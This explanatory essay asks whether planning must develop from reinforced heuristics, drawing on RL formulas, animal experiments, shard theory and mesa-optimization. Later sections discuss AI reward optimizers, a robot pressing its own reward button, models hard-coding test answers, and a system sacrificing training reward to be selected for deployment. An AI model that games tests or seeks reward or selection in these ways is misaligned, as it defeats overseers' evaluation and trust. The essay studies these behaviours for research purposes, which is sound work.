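# Whether planning must grow out of reinforced heuristics, and how a capacity to plan emerges

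## What planning, heuristics and reinforcement are, and how to tell them apart

Planning is choosing an action by forming possible courses of action, predicting their consequences and comparing them. People plan when they work out a chess move or a journey, and some computer programs do something similar. Much behaviour is simpler, with an animal or a person in a familiar situation repeating whatever brought reward there before. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about how an agent gets from repeating rewarded actions to planning. On one view, an agent can plan only after reward has built up a stock of simple if-then responses. Rival views trace planning to the learner's architecture, to the demands of the task, or to imitation of people who already plan.

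Suppose a woman turns left at the same junction every morning on her drive to work. The sight of the junction may trigger the turn, because she has turned left there hundreds of times and arrived on time. Or she may reason that left leads to Cedar Street, which is the fastest way to the office, and that the road on the right is slower. Both look the same to a passenger until the day she hears on the radio that roadworks have closed Cedar Street. If she chooses by prediction, she will turn right that morning. If the junction triggers the turn, she may well turn left despite the news. Morris and Cushman (2019) use a similar case in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* to point out that people do both.

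In this debate, a heuristic is a learned response that features of the situation set off, without any prediction of its consequences at the time of acting. The triggered turn is a heuristic in this sense. Its consequences explain why she learned it, but she does not predict them at the junction.

### Reward, value and models

Reinforcement is a change that makes a behaviour more likely in similar situations because reward followed it. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) traces this principle back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect". In modern versions, the strengthening comes from a prediction error, the gap between the reward an agent got and the reward it expected.

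Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that grew from this idea, treats an agent as moving from state to state by taking actions and collecting rewards. The agent's policy is its mapping from situations to actions. Planners and creatures of habit both have one, so calling something a policy doesn't specify how the agent chooses. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. A world model is whatever in the agent predicts what will follow from an action in a given state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds this last term used loosely for learned simulators, video generators and even policies, which can contain a model of the world implicitly.

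Morris and Cushman write out the two ways of arriving at the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A model-based agent computes it when it needs it:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $T$ is the probability that the action leads to the next state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward for getting there. For each possible next state, the agent adds the reward to the value of the best action available from that state, then weights the sum by the state's probability. For the driver, $T$ is her knowledge that left leads to Cedar Street, and $R$ is her knowledge that Cedar Street is fast. She needs both, because with $T$ alone she could predict where every road goes but would have no reason to prefer one.

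A model-free agent stores a value for each action and adjusts it after the fact:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, $r$ is the reward received, and $\alpha$ sets how far each experience moves the estimate. No term records where an action leads, so this agent has learned that turning left here is good but has learned nothing about Cedar Street.

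Suppose the drive has two junctions, she turns left at both, and arriving on time counts as a reward of 1. All values start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. After the first trip the second turn is worth 0.5, but the first is still worth 0, because the second turn had no value yet when she made the first. On the second trip the first turn rises to 0.25 and the second to 0.75. Value gradually spreads back from the end of the journey towards its start. This is a slow solution to credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions or computations a reward should strengthen. A faster rule lets the final reward strengthen both turns directly, and the learning algorithm that Daw and colleagues fitted to human choices mixes the two rules in adjustable proportions.

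The term "model-free" has two meanings. Morris and Cushman use it for an agent that decides without storing or using knowledge of where actions lead. In machine learning, it usually describes how engineers built and trained a system. Model-free learning in this sense is learning from reward without an explicit world model written into the system, while model-based learning is learning a world model, or being given one, and using it to evaluate actions. A network trained by a model-free method may or may not learn to predict consequences internally, so it isn't necessarily model-free in Morris and Cushman's sense.

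Some programs have a built-in planner, a search procedure that their designers wrote. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, sort systems by how much of the planning process the designers supplied. AlphaZero, a program for board games, is given both the rules of the game and a hand-coded search. MuZero learns its own model of the game but keeps the hand-coded search. Thinker, a more recent agent, learns the search as well. Other networks have neither an explicit model nor an explicit search. If such a network plans, training produced the planning.

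### A three-part test of planning

Older definitions in reinforcement learning required the agent to consult an explicit world model, which would rule out such networks by definition. Bush and colleagues loosen the requirement. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
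3. The plans influence what it does.

This is close to how other fields use the word. In classical AI, planning meant searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists define it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in their review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, describe search through a branching tree of possible futures as the main framework for modelling how people plan.

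Each condition rules something out. The driver may know that she will turn left at this junction and the next because she always does. Without evaluation, this forecast of her own habits is not a plan. She may also imagine the other road and judge it better, but still turn left out of habit. In that case, she has formed and evaluated a plan, but it did not influence what she did.

Bush and colleagues apply the test to a network by examining its internal activity. They train simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to read the agent's future moves from that activity. They then check whether the decoded plan improves before the agent acts, and whether behaviour follows when they alter the plan themselves. Evaluation is probably the hardest condition to establish this way. Their evidence for it is that the agent avoids or improves bad plans, but a network might have learned to fix plans that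 look wrong without predicting where they lead. Behaviour alone is even weaker evidence. Bush and colleagues began from the observation that a network playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban does better with extra time to compute, but they did not accept this as proof of planning, since other mechanisms might produce the same benefit.

The test covers only planning at the moment of decision. In background planning, an agent uses a world model during training to improve its policy or value function, and can then act later without predicting anything. The improved policy or value function is a heuristic by the definition above, so planning can produce heuristics as well as develop from them.

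### What intending a consequence adds

An agent that predicts consequences will predict many that it does not intend. It intends a consequence only if that consequence is part of what its plan is meant to bring about. The philosopher Michael Bratman illustrated this with two bomber pilots, in a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy population. The other bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school beside it. Both foresee the children's deaths and weigh them, but only the first pilot uses the deaths as a means to his end. If the children had left the day before, only the second pilot would still have had a reason for his raid.

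Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people use to coordinate what they do over time. Intentions therefore need to be consistent with one another. Someone can reasonably want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but intending both would be irrational. In his later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises it, an intention also resists reconsideration and prompts reasoning about means, and plans are typically partial, with details to fill in as the time approaches.

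*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymised 2026 conference abstract, criticises this picture from the perspective of reinforcement learning. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. It reads Bratman as saying that an intention ends deliberation about what to pursue and only then starts a search for means. In a simulation, however, the agent computes the value of an end by running through the steps that lead to it, so it selects means and ends together.

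This describes the model-based equation correctly, but it is less relevant to what an intention does once the agent has it. A driver who worked out her route afresh at every junction would pass the three-part test without having any standing commitment, and Bratman is mostly interested in the commitment. The dispute over reinforced heuristics is about planning as simulation and comparison. Whether an agent also holds on to its plans is a separate question, and Bratman allows for intermediate cases. A person who reaches up to catch an unexpected ball does so intentionally, unlike one who blinks at it, but perhaps without having any intention to act.

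### Two behavioural tests

Rats cannot explain why they act as they do, and people's explanations of their own actions are not always reliable. Psychologists therefore set up situations in which planning and habit would lead to different actions.

Outcome devaluation is the older method. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then spoils the food away from the lever. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze experiments, reports that the most common way to do this since the 1980s has been to pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses without delivering any food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains the reasons for this procedure. Pressing the lever never makes the rat ill, so punishment cannot have weakened the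 pressing directly. And because no food arrives during the test, the rat cannot learn then that pressing now brings something unpleasant. If pressing drops at once, the rat must have combined two things it learned separately: the lever brings this food, and this food is now bad. Researchers call such action goal-directed. If the rat keeps pressing, they call it a habit.

A second test, contingency degradation, breaks the link between the lever and the food without devaluing the food. The experimenter delivers food whether or not the rat presses. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* treats a fall in pressing during this test as the other mark of goal-directed behaviour.

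In a devaluation test, an immediate drop in responding is good evidence that the animal represents what its action brings. Persistence is weaker evidence of habit because it has several possible causes, including a failed devaluation. In many human studies, participants eat one snack until they are full and then get another chance to work for it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of them still wanted the snack for later. They replaced the food with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Far fewer people then behaved as if from habit, and those who did tended to be the ones for whom the devaluation had worked least well. Other researchers had taken the same kind of persistence as a sign that habits form within a day.

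Passing the test also requires less than planning a journey does. The rat has to predict one outcome of one action, but it does not have to string actions together or compare several sequences.

The two-step task comes closer. Daw and colleagues gave 17 people about 200 rounds of a game in which a first choice, between options here called left and right, leads by chance to a green or a yellow screen. A second choice on that screen may win money. Left leads to green 70% of the time and yellow 30%, and right does the reverse. The chances of winning on each screen gradually change, so players have to keep learning.

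Suppose yellow is now worth 1 and green 0. A planner values left at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and right at 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. It goes right. Now take a model-free learner that has just chosen left, landed on yellow by a rare move, and won. Reward followed left, so left becomes more likely, even though right is the better way back to yellow. (This assumes that the win strengthens the first choice directly, and not only through the value of the screen in between.) The same reasoning covers every combination of screen and result:

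| What happened after choosing left | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Green (common), win | More likely to repeat left | More likely to repeat left |
| Green (common), no win | Less likely | Less likely |
| Yellow (rare), win | More likely | Less likely |
| Yellow (rare), no win | Less likely | More likely |

Only the rare moves distinguish the strategies, so the task needs many rounds. Most groups of people show a mixture of the two patterns.

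Critics have pointed out that each strategy can look like the other. A player might plan by choosing among fixed sequences such as "left, then left", and carry out the whole sequence whatever screen comes up. Afterwards she knows that she won but not which colour she passed through, so she repeats the sequence and looks model-free. Morris and Cushman replaced the win-or-nothing reward with amounts from −5 to 5 to tell these cases apart. Mistaking a heuristic for planning is more worrying for anyone looking for planning. After long practice, a player could learn the heuristic "if yellow was rewarded last time, go right", which reproduces the planner's column exactly. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* suggests limiting practice, or occasionally reversing which option leads to which colour, so that no fixed rule of this kind keeps working.

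Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* indicate that planning earns no more in the original task than model-free choice does, so a player who shows no sign of planning may be able to plan but have no incentive to.

### Three claims in the word "need"

When someone says that planning needs reinforced heuristics, the sentence can carry three claims of very different strength.

The logical claim is that planning is impossible without reinforced heuristics. One clear case of an agent that plans but never had any would refute it. Agents with built-in planners seem to be such cases. AlphaZero's search, for example, runs from the first move of its first game, before any reward. Anyone who defends the claim has to either restrict it to agents that must learn to plan or argue that search without learned values isn't really planning.

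The temporal claim is that heuristics come before planning. This could be true of every known animal and network even if heuristics contribute nothing to planning, just as children get their milk teeth before they learn to read without the teeth helping them read. To test the claim, researchers have to observe an agent throughout its learning with a method that can detect early planning. The weaknesses of the behavioural tests make this difficult.

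The practical claim is that training is faster, uses fewer resources, or produces a better planner when learners acquire reinforced heuristics before they learn to plan. One counterexample would not refute this. Testing it requires comparing learners that had the heuristic stage with learners that did not, given the same total experience, and the result may differ from task to task.

All of these concern heuristics built by reward, but a planner can also learn in other ways. Zhu describes policies learned directly from demonstrations, without reward, and language models that learn to predict text before any training by reward begins. Learning to predict could supply a world model, and imitation could supply ready-made responses or perhaps the practice of planning itself. So an early stage without planning does not show that reinforcement was at work in that stage. Reward can also act on planning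 directly, rather than through heuristics, if it strengthens the computations a network uses to compare options.

Human examples rarely separate these histories. A passenger who has watched the drive to the office many times knows that a left turn at the junction leads to Cedar Street, though nobody ever rewarded her for turning there. The first time she drives, she can plan the route from what she saw. A defender of the logical claim will answer that she already has a lifetime of reinforced responses from other situations, and nothing about the drive can rule that out.

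## The view that planning grows out of reinforced heuristics

The defender's answer about the passenger relies on a general view of how planning emerges. In this view, some of an agent's reinforced responses come to depend on its predictions, and once it has enough of these responses, it can compare whole courses of action.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an older version of this picture in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), where he arranged creatures on a ladder. Darwinian creatures, on the lowest rung, are born with fixed behaviour and live or die by it. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different responses and repeat those that are reinforced. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test actions in an inner model of the world before risking any of them in the real one. Gregorian creatures, on the top rung and named after the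 psychologist Richard Gregory, also borrow tools for thinking, such as words, from their culture.

Creatures on each rung use the same procedure of generating options and then testing them. A Skinnerian creature tests its options by acting on them, which works only as long as none of its early mistakes kills it. Imagination, on this account, is the same trial and error carried out in a Popperian creature's head, where a bad idea can fail harmlessly.

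The ladder ranks creatures by what they can do, though, so it doesn't commit Dennett to the view that every planner starts life as a Skinnerian creature, or that planning is built from conditioned responses. A creature that tests actions in imagination needs some way to reject the bad ones, and in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) Dennett suggested that bodily reactions such as nausea and fear help it do so. Many of those reactions could have evolved without any learning from reward.

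### From grabbing juice to planning for it

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner gave a similar account, called shard theory, of how human values form within a single lifetime. A shard is a set of influences on decisions, built by similar past rewards, that becomes active in similar situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. This has a lasting influence on later decisions about friends.

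Pope and Turner's main example of how planning develops is a baby who likes juice. At first she has no plan. Her arms flail, some juice ends up in her mouth, and the sugar triggers reward. Credit assignment strengthens whatever preceded the reward, and after enough repetitions she reflexively grabs and drinks juice when it is in front of her.

Meanwhile her brain has been learning, without needing reward, to predict what she will see, hear and feel next. This gives her a first, crude world model, in which the room still contains things she can't see. Suppose the model places a juice pouch within reach but behind her. She happens to turn round and see the pouch, and the old reflex makes her grab it. Reward now strengthens both the grab and her tendency to turn when her model places juice behind her. She now responds to where she believes the juice is, as well as to the sight of it.

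By this time she has also learned to predict what her own movements do. Reward can therefore build responses of the form "if this movement will bring juice into view, make it". Pope and Turner call these proto-planning.

Other rewards have been building other shards, such as one for the company of adults. A baby who turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets neither, so reward favours settling on one course. Pope and Turner describe the result as a planner for which shards bid. "Bid" is a metaphor for influencing which plans the baby adopts. An active juice shard makes her more likely to adopt plans that her model predicts will lead to juice, while another active shard may make the same plans less likely.

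The best reason to think heuristics come first is that turning around brings the baby no reward unless she then grabs the juice. Suppose, with invented figures, that she turns at random in one moment out of ten and that without a learned reflex she grabs visible juice one time in fifty. A turn will then end in juice about once in 500 moments. If the reflex makes her grab nine times in ten, this happens 45 times in 500, so reward can strengthen the turn 45 times as often. This supports the practical claim that heuristics speed up the learning of planning. It doesn't support the logical claim that planning must grow out of them, since turning would sometimes be rewarded anyway, and an inborn grasp or a helpful adult could replace the learned reflex.

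Proto-planning falls between the earlier definitions of a heuristic and of planning. The baby predicts a consequence when she acts, which a heuristic doesn't involve, but she doesn't compare it with any other consequence, as planning requires. The two behavioural tests would probably have different results. She would stop turning at once if she learned that turning no longer brought juice into view. But if juice had made her ill in another room, she might well keep turning, because the prediction of juice triggers the response whatever juice is now worth to her.

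The step from there to comparing whole plans is the least developed part of the account. An early critic complained that shard theory begins with simple if-then rules and ends with shards that resemble rational agents negotiating. The critic asked what happens in between, and whether the theory had just moved the thing it was supposed to explain inside the head. A defender replied by quoting the juice passage. That passage explains how a heuristic can become tied to a world model, but it contains much less about how a search through multi-step plans would arise.

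The idea that heuristics bid for control of behaviour has some support from biology. In one account of the lamprey, a jawless fish, separate brain regions handle behaviours such as fleeing, mating and tracking prey. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, which releases the action with the strongest signal. But a lamprey presumably inherits many of these behaviours, so competition between responses is not evidence that reward produced them.

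### From fixed responses to a planning loop

Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, describes more of the intermediate steps using an imaginary agent that learns to play platform video games. It starts with fixed responses, such as jumping when a projectile approaches and moving right when the exit is to the right.

If the designers now make jump height vary from level to level, the agent learns to make a test jump at the start and adjust its other movements to match. This takes no planning, because height is a single number and the agent can calculate the adjustments from it with a fixed formula.

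Next the designers let rules combine. In some levels the jump command also fires a shot, so the agent must avoid jumping near fragile vases, and it shouldn't attack an enemy by jumping under a spiked ceiling. Ten such rules, each on or off, would give 1,024 kinds of level, and an agent can't easily store a separate adjustment for each. It has to work out adjustments that training never taught it. Ruthenis argues that to do so it needs some internal standard of success, and so it comes to contain a goal. At this stage the agent learns by trial and error within a level, changing its responses according to how well it has done by that standard, but it doesn't plan.

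Experiments can break vases or kill the character, so rehearsing first would be safer. The agent already has responses to spikes, vases and jumps, and from these it can develop a simple model of how they interact. At first the model describes a typical level, and the agent uses it to practise. This is background planning, so the heuristics still choose the actions. But if levels vary enough, a typical level stops being a good guide, and the agent needs a model of the particular one it is in. With that model it can plan in a loop, proposing a sequence of moves, predicting the result, and trying another sequence if the result is poor.

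At first the old responses influence the agent's actions more than the loop does. Training gradually gives more influence to whichever works better. As the loop gains influence, it leads the agent into more unfamiliar situations, where fixed responses fail and planning is more useful, so training strengthens the loop further. Ruthenis expects planning to dominate in the end.

This account depends largely on the variety of the levels. If the designers never changed the rules, the agent could stop at the first stage and do well. The sequence is therefore a claim about what happens when a learner that begins with heuristics meets a task they can't solve, and someone who thinks that tasks produce planning could accept most of it.

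Ruthenis warns that nobody has observed such a process and that the details are surely wrong. Pope and Turner also call their account speculative. The two accounts show that a gradual route from heuristics to planning is conceivable, but not that any particular learner has taken it.

### Why the order might be forced

Both stories rest on the idea that reward can strengthen only what already occurs. A working planner has several parts, and some of them seem useless alone. A learner is unlikely to stumble on all of them at once, so it must build the planner from pieces that already earn reward.

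One of the simplest rules for training a network on reward shows how far this is true. The rule, called REINFORCE, belongs to a family known as policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. An action that the agent never tries gets no credit of its own, so the premise holds in this respect. For example, a baby who never turns round can't learn from the reward for turning.

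However, the formula describes actions and has no term for the thought or computation that produced them. An update can make an action more likely by changing weights that had little to do with choosing it the first time. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected the essay that November because this isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. In the revised version, he writes that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

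In a footnote, he keeps a weaker claim, that a network probably learns more easily when it can build on concepts it already has. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can readily learn to run from large furry animals. This is plausible, but it implies only that some routes to planning are easier than others.

Even if planning needs precursors, reinforced heuristics may not be the important ones. Pope and Turner say that the baby can learn proto-planning because predictive learning has already built most of the machinery. By the time reward strengthens the turn, she can represent a pouch she doesn't see and predict what her movements will do. Reinforcement's remaining role is to connect predictions to action, favour some outcomes over others, and discourage dithering.

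In terms of the three-part test, reinforcement would then supply the preferences used to evaluate plans and the link from plans to behaviour. Planning needs both, but reward could supply them without a long stage of if-then responses. If the baby's predictions were good enough early on, reward could strengthen "do what will bring juice" from the beginning. She may develop if-then responses first only because she learns to grab faster than she learns to predict. Other writers would give reinforcement an even smaller role. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks the brain has a planner built in, and Schmied objects that people learn to plan from one another.

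Another argument that heuristics come before planning starts with a working planner: a search procedure that takes a world model and a description of a desired outcome, and returns actions that would bring the outcome about. The procedure does nothing without the description, and Ruthenis, in *Value Formation*, asks where a newly formed search would get one.

The search may not come to aim at whatever the training process rewards, even though that is the obvious target. The agent's world model may not represent it, just as Stone Age people had no concept of the genes that evolution was selecting. Even if the model does represent it, a precise description could take many small changes to build. The search would contribute nothing until then, so training would not reward the intermediate steps. Aiming the search directly at reward would also bypass the information about how to act that is built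 into the heuristics, much of which isn't in the world model.

The heuristics, by contrast, already exist. Each tends to produce a local result, such as winning at chess, and together they earn a fair amount of reward. A training process that makes only small improvements would therefore connect the search to the heuristics first.

Much of this conclusion follows from Ruthenis's assumption that the heuristics already secure, say, half of the available reward when search appears. If search developed earlier, while the heuristics were few and poor, they would be a bad source of targets. Ruthenis explains here why an agent with many good heuristics would use them to guide a new planner, but gives no reason why every agent must have them first.

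Inheritance could also supply some targets. One commenter on shard theory noted that genes account for part of the variation in people's biases and political attitudes. Turner replied that genes needn't specify the attitudes themselves. Mathematical skill seems to be heritable too, and evolution probably never hard-coded mathematics. Genes may instead affect how brain regions learn. The reply is reasonable for political attitudes, but shard theory itself depends on an inborn reward for sugar. A baby who could predict sweetness might be able to aim at it without ever having had a grabbing reflex.

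### What the early heuristics do to a planner's aims

If heuristics come first, they may determine the later planner's goals. This part of the view matters most to people who worry about AI, because many of them expected a capable system trained on reward to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner calls such a system a reward optimizer, which he defines as one that reliably takes the reward when it must choose between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without reward.

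His counterexample is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button to reward it, and each press strengthens responses to do with rubbish, such as grabbing whatever looks like rubbish in the centre of its view. Later the robot becomes intelligent enough to understand that it could press the button itself, and to predict that doing so would reinforce button-pressing. But past reward built the influences that evaluate this plan, and they favour clean floors. If the robot became a button-presser, it would leave rubbish lying about, so the plan is bad by its present standards.

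The order of learning is crucial. If the robot had been thinking about reward from the start, training could have strengthened those thoughts instead. Turner sees no more reason to expect this than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to learn to care about blue walls. Reward and a clean floor arrive together throughout training, so selecting for one also selects for the other. He does expect some weaker concern for reward to develop later, as it does in some people.

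Ruthenis gives the early heuristics a less lasting role. At first they steer the new planner. Pain can determine which problem it works on, fear can keep it from considering certain plans, and a startled step backwards can override its recommendation. The planner then begins to model the heuristics by imagining situations, predicting how the heuristics would respond, and inferring what each tends to achieve. This turns a set of chess heuristics into an explicit aim of winning at chess. An agent whose aims change with every situation undermines its own efforts, so Ruthenis expects pressure to merge these aims into a single objective, which the planner then pursues in its own way.

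On both accounts, the heuristics supply the planner's first aims. The accounts differ on whether the heuristics keep their influence once the planner can examine them. In shard theory, they remain influences that plans have to satisfy. There is evidence for both sides in human behaviour. People flinch from plans they have judged to be good, but they can also reason out a new policy and follow it against habit. One critic of shard theory observes that a prisoner in a dystopia could convincingly act out whatever values the captors wanted to see. A shard theorist can answer that the wish to survive is a shard and directs the performance. That may be right, but if any reasoned policy counts as the work of some shard, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

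In September 2023 Turner added a note to his essay saying that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. He still thinks the main lessons apply more generally, though he also says the choice of algorithm will affect which values develop. The argument does need some limit, because a planner designed to search for whatever yields the most reward targets reward from the start. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward.

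The writer known as gwern argues that the claim fails even within the restricted setting. An answer in the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a game with two options, left and right, only one of which is rewarded. When left is rewarded, a simple network with no memory learns to choose it. If the experimenter then stops training and rewards right instead, the network keeps choosing left. In a second case, the experimenter gives a network with memory the record of its past rewards and trains it by the same model-free method, switching the rewarded option from time to time. After training ends, this network will lose perhaps five times following a switch and then change sides, with no change to its weights. On gwern's reading, training has produced an inner learner that models its environment and pursues reward.

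This is a good objection to inferring a trained agent's aims directly from its training method, but it is a weaker example of planning. According to the same answer, a one-line rule that counts recent rewards and switches when there are too few could replace the trained network. Such a rule predicts nothing, so the switching alone can't show that the network predicts anything.

Another contributor to the thread, who has a background in cognitive neuroscience, thinks that people aim at reward but do so badly. For example, they sacrifice themselves for others, and most say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that simulates a life of ideal experiences. The contributor attributes this to rough estimates that give a few vivid outcomes too much weight, and expects more capable people to aim at future reward more accurately. If so,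 better planning would weaken the influence of early heuristics. A sceptic in the same exchange replied that highly rational people make both choices in such cases, so any effect is probably small.

The argument from order is harder to defend for language models, because some of the text they learn to predict before any training by reward is about reward. The robot had no concept of reward while its first responses were forming. Turner noted in the original essay that he had not yet analysed the case of language models. In December 2025 he withdrew the argument that systems can't start seeking reward early in training because they don't yet know about it. A language model may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement begins, and reinforcement could strengthen them. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reward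 training won't produce one spontaneously.

Misbehaviour alone doesn't easily show whether a model is planning. A model that hard-codes the answers to a programming test may be acting on a learned response to tests, or it may have planned to get a high score. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes such rote tricks from motives directed at future reward or selection. One such motive is the wish to be chosen for deployment, which could lead a system to give up reward during training. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favourably, later added that he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. He said the essay's basic point still holds, since that point is only that reward isn't a system's aim by definition.

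Other readers doubt that shard theory makes predictions at all. One sympathetic reader accepted that reward-trained agents acquire shards, but thought the definition was so broad that it was hard to derive surprising, testable predictions from it for policy-gradient training. Turner himself has said that "theory" may have been the wrong word. In a retrospective on the essay, he also says he is less committed to predicting which shards will form. He now expects the most important AI systems to be language models that other software equips with tools, rather than networks that are themselves agents.

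## The view that planning comes readily from the architecture or the task

Researchers who doubt that planning has to grow out of reinforced heuristics explain its origin in two ways. Some think the learner's design includes a planner, which can start predicting and comparing outcomes as soon as the learner knows anything about the world. Others think training will produce a planner that nobody designed, provided the tasks are too varied for fixed responses to work well. One commenter on shard theory combined the two ideas, suggesting that the brain may have an inborn bias towards planning circuits, but that a large enough network trained on reward would develop them anyway.

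### A planner in the design

Byrnes holds the design view about the brain. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes a learner that builds a predictive model of itself and its surroundings from experience, learns to predict immediate and long-term rewards, and takes the actions it predicts will lead to high reward. In a computer program, each of these three parts would be a separate piece of code, so the program would plan regardless of what it learned. Byrnes thinks people learn their intelligence within a lifetime using a system of this kind, and that evolution provided the learning algorithms, the layout of the network and the reward function.

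In Byrnes's account, reward still determines what an agent plans for, but it doesn't teach the agent to plan. Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary agent called DEDRA, who can plan but begins with no desires. A simple-minded "demon", which stands for the learning rule, edits her desires by comparing how much she wanted something with how much reward it brought. If her desire for something was 10 and the reward was −5, the demon lowers the appeal of whatever she was thinking about at the time.

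Byrnes uses the example of eating prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. By the time he first tried it, years of predictive learning had given him a world model that contained cakes, bakeries, telephones and himself. The taste caused his brainstem to trigger inborn reactions, such as salivating, that were stronger than his brain had predicted. This prediction error updated a set of learned predictors that Byrnes calls thought assessors. They take his current thought as input, so afterward just thinking about eating the cake led them to predict something good.

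Two years later he wants another slice. An idle thought about the cake weakly activates the idea of eating it, a possible plan to get some activates it more strongly, and a decision to carry out the plan activates it most strongly. Each step raises what Byrnes calls valence, the brain's score for how good the current thought is. The brain keeps thoughts with high valence and drops those with negative valence, so his thinking tends to move from daydreams towards phoning the bakery, even though nobody has ever rewarded him for phoning a bakery about this cake.

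He also describes a case in which he thinks about ordering the cake for next week while he is feeling sick. His thought assessors predict that the plan will lead to eating, and his brainstem, which receives signals about the state of his body, rates it lower. The plan then feels unpleasant, even though he knows he will be well by the time the cake arrives. He may order it anyway, because the predicted long-term value outweighs the nausea or because he sees himself as having good foresight. His brain therefore evaluates the plan anew as he considers it, and the result can change with his condition before he has any new experience of the cake.

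Pope and Turner's story about the baby and the juice also starts with a sweet taste, but in it reward builds up responses that later come to depend on predictions. In Byrnes's story, reward attaches value to a concept in the world model, which gives any plan connected to that concept some appeal. If he is right, a learner can plan for something after a single good experience of it, without a stock of if-then responses.

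The weakest part of the account is the step from a valued concept to a good plan. Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of it and relies on intuition. One reader asked why a brain that works this way doesn't just daydream, since vividly imagining a mouthful of cake should activate the concept more than thinking about buying eggs and milk. Byrnes gave an answer he called slightly vague. People can tell a workable plan from a fantasy, so he thinks some signals in the cortex must mark the difference, and learning continually updates the valence of thoughts. Presumably the learner finds out that daydreaming about cake doesn't lead to getting any. In that case, reinforcement would help make an inborn planner useful.

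### Does this remove the earlier stage or relocate it?

On Byrnes's account, a person does not need to spend a long stage of life relying on reinforced heuristics before being able to plan. But the inborn reactions to sugar and nausea are also simple responses, and he describes some of them as heuristics that evolution hard-coded. They are not heuristics as defined here because nobody learned them. A defender of the logical claim could reply that natural selection is a kind of reinforcement, which strengthened useful responses over many generations before any animal could plan. The defender could also argue that a computer program's search procedure depends on reinforced heuristics, because the programmer who wrote it had to learn to plan and might have relied on such heuristics as a child.

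This reply saves the claim by changing it from one about what an agent has to go through before it can plan to one about what must have happened at some point in the history of the agent or its makers. An engineer could accept the new claim and still build a planner that starts with no reinforced responses, as the designers of AlphaZero and MuZero did. The new claim is also very hard to test, because any planner has some history in which a critic could look for heuristics.

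The design view does not explain, however, how animals came to plan. No programmer wrote a planner for them, so something about the problems they faced must have made planning worth having. This suggests that tasks can produce planning.

### Why varied tasks might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives influential reasons for this view. It distinguishes a training process from the network it produces. The paper calls the learning algorithm the base optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. The resulting network usually doesn't search for anything. An image classifier, for example, makes few errors because training selected weights that make few errors, not because it looks for ways to reduce them. But training could also produce a network that runs its own search,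 which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. A network that plans by searching through courses of action would be a mesa-optimizer.

Their argument from generalisation measures the work of finding a good policy by how many times an optimizer has to halve the set of possibilities. They suggest that reaching a given level of performance in an environment requires some minimum number of halvings. For example, a driver who passes 20 junctions with two exits each has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible routes, and picking out one of them takes 20 halvings. If training has to store separate routes to 1,000 destinations, it needs 20,000 halvings, and the driver still won't know the way to any other destination. If she has a map and a search procedure instead, she can use 20 halvings to find a route to a particular destination when she needs to go there.

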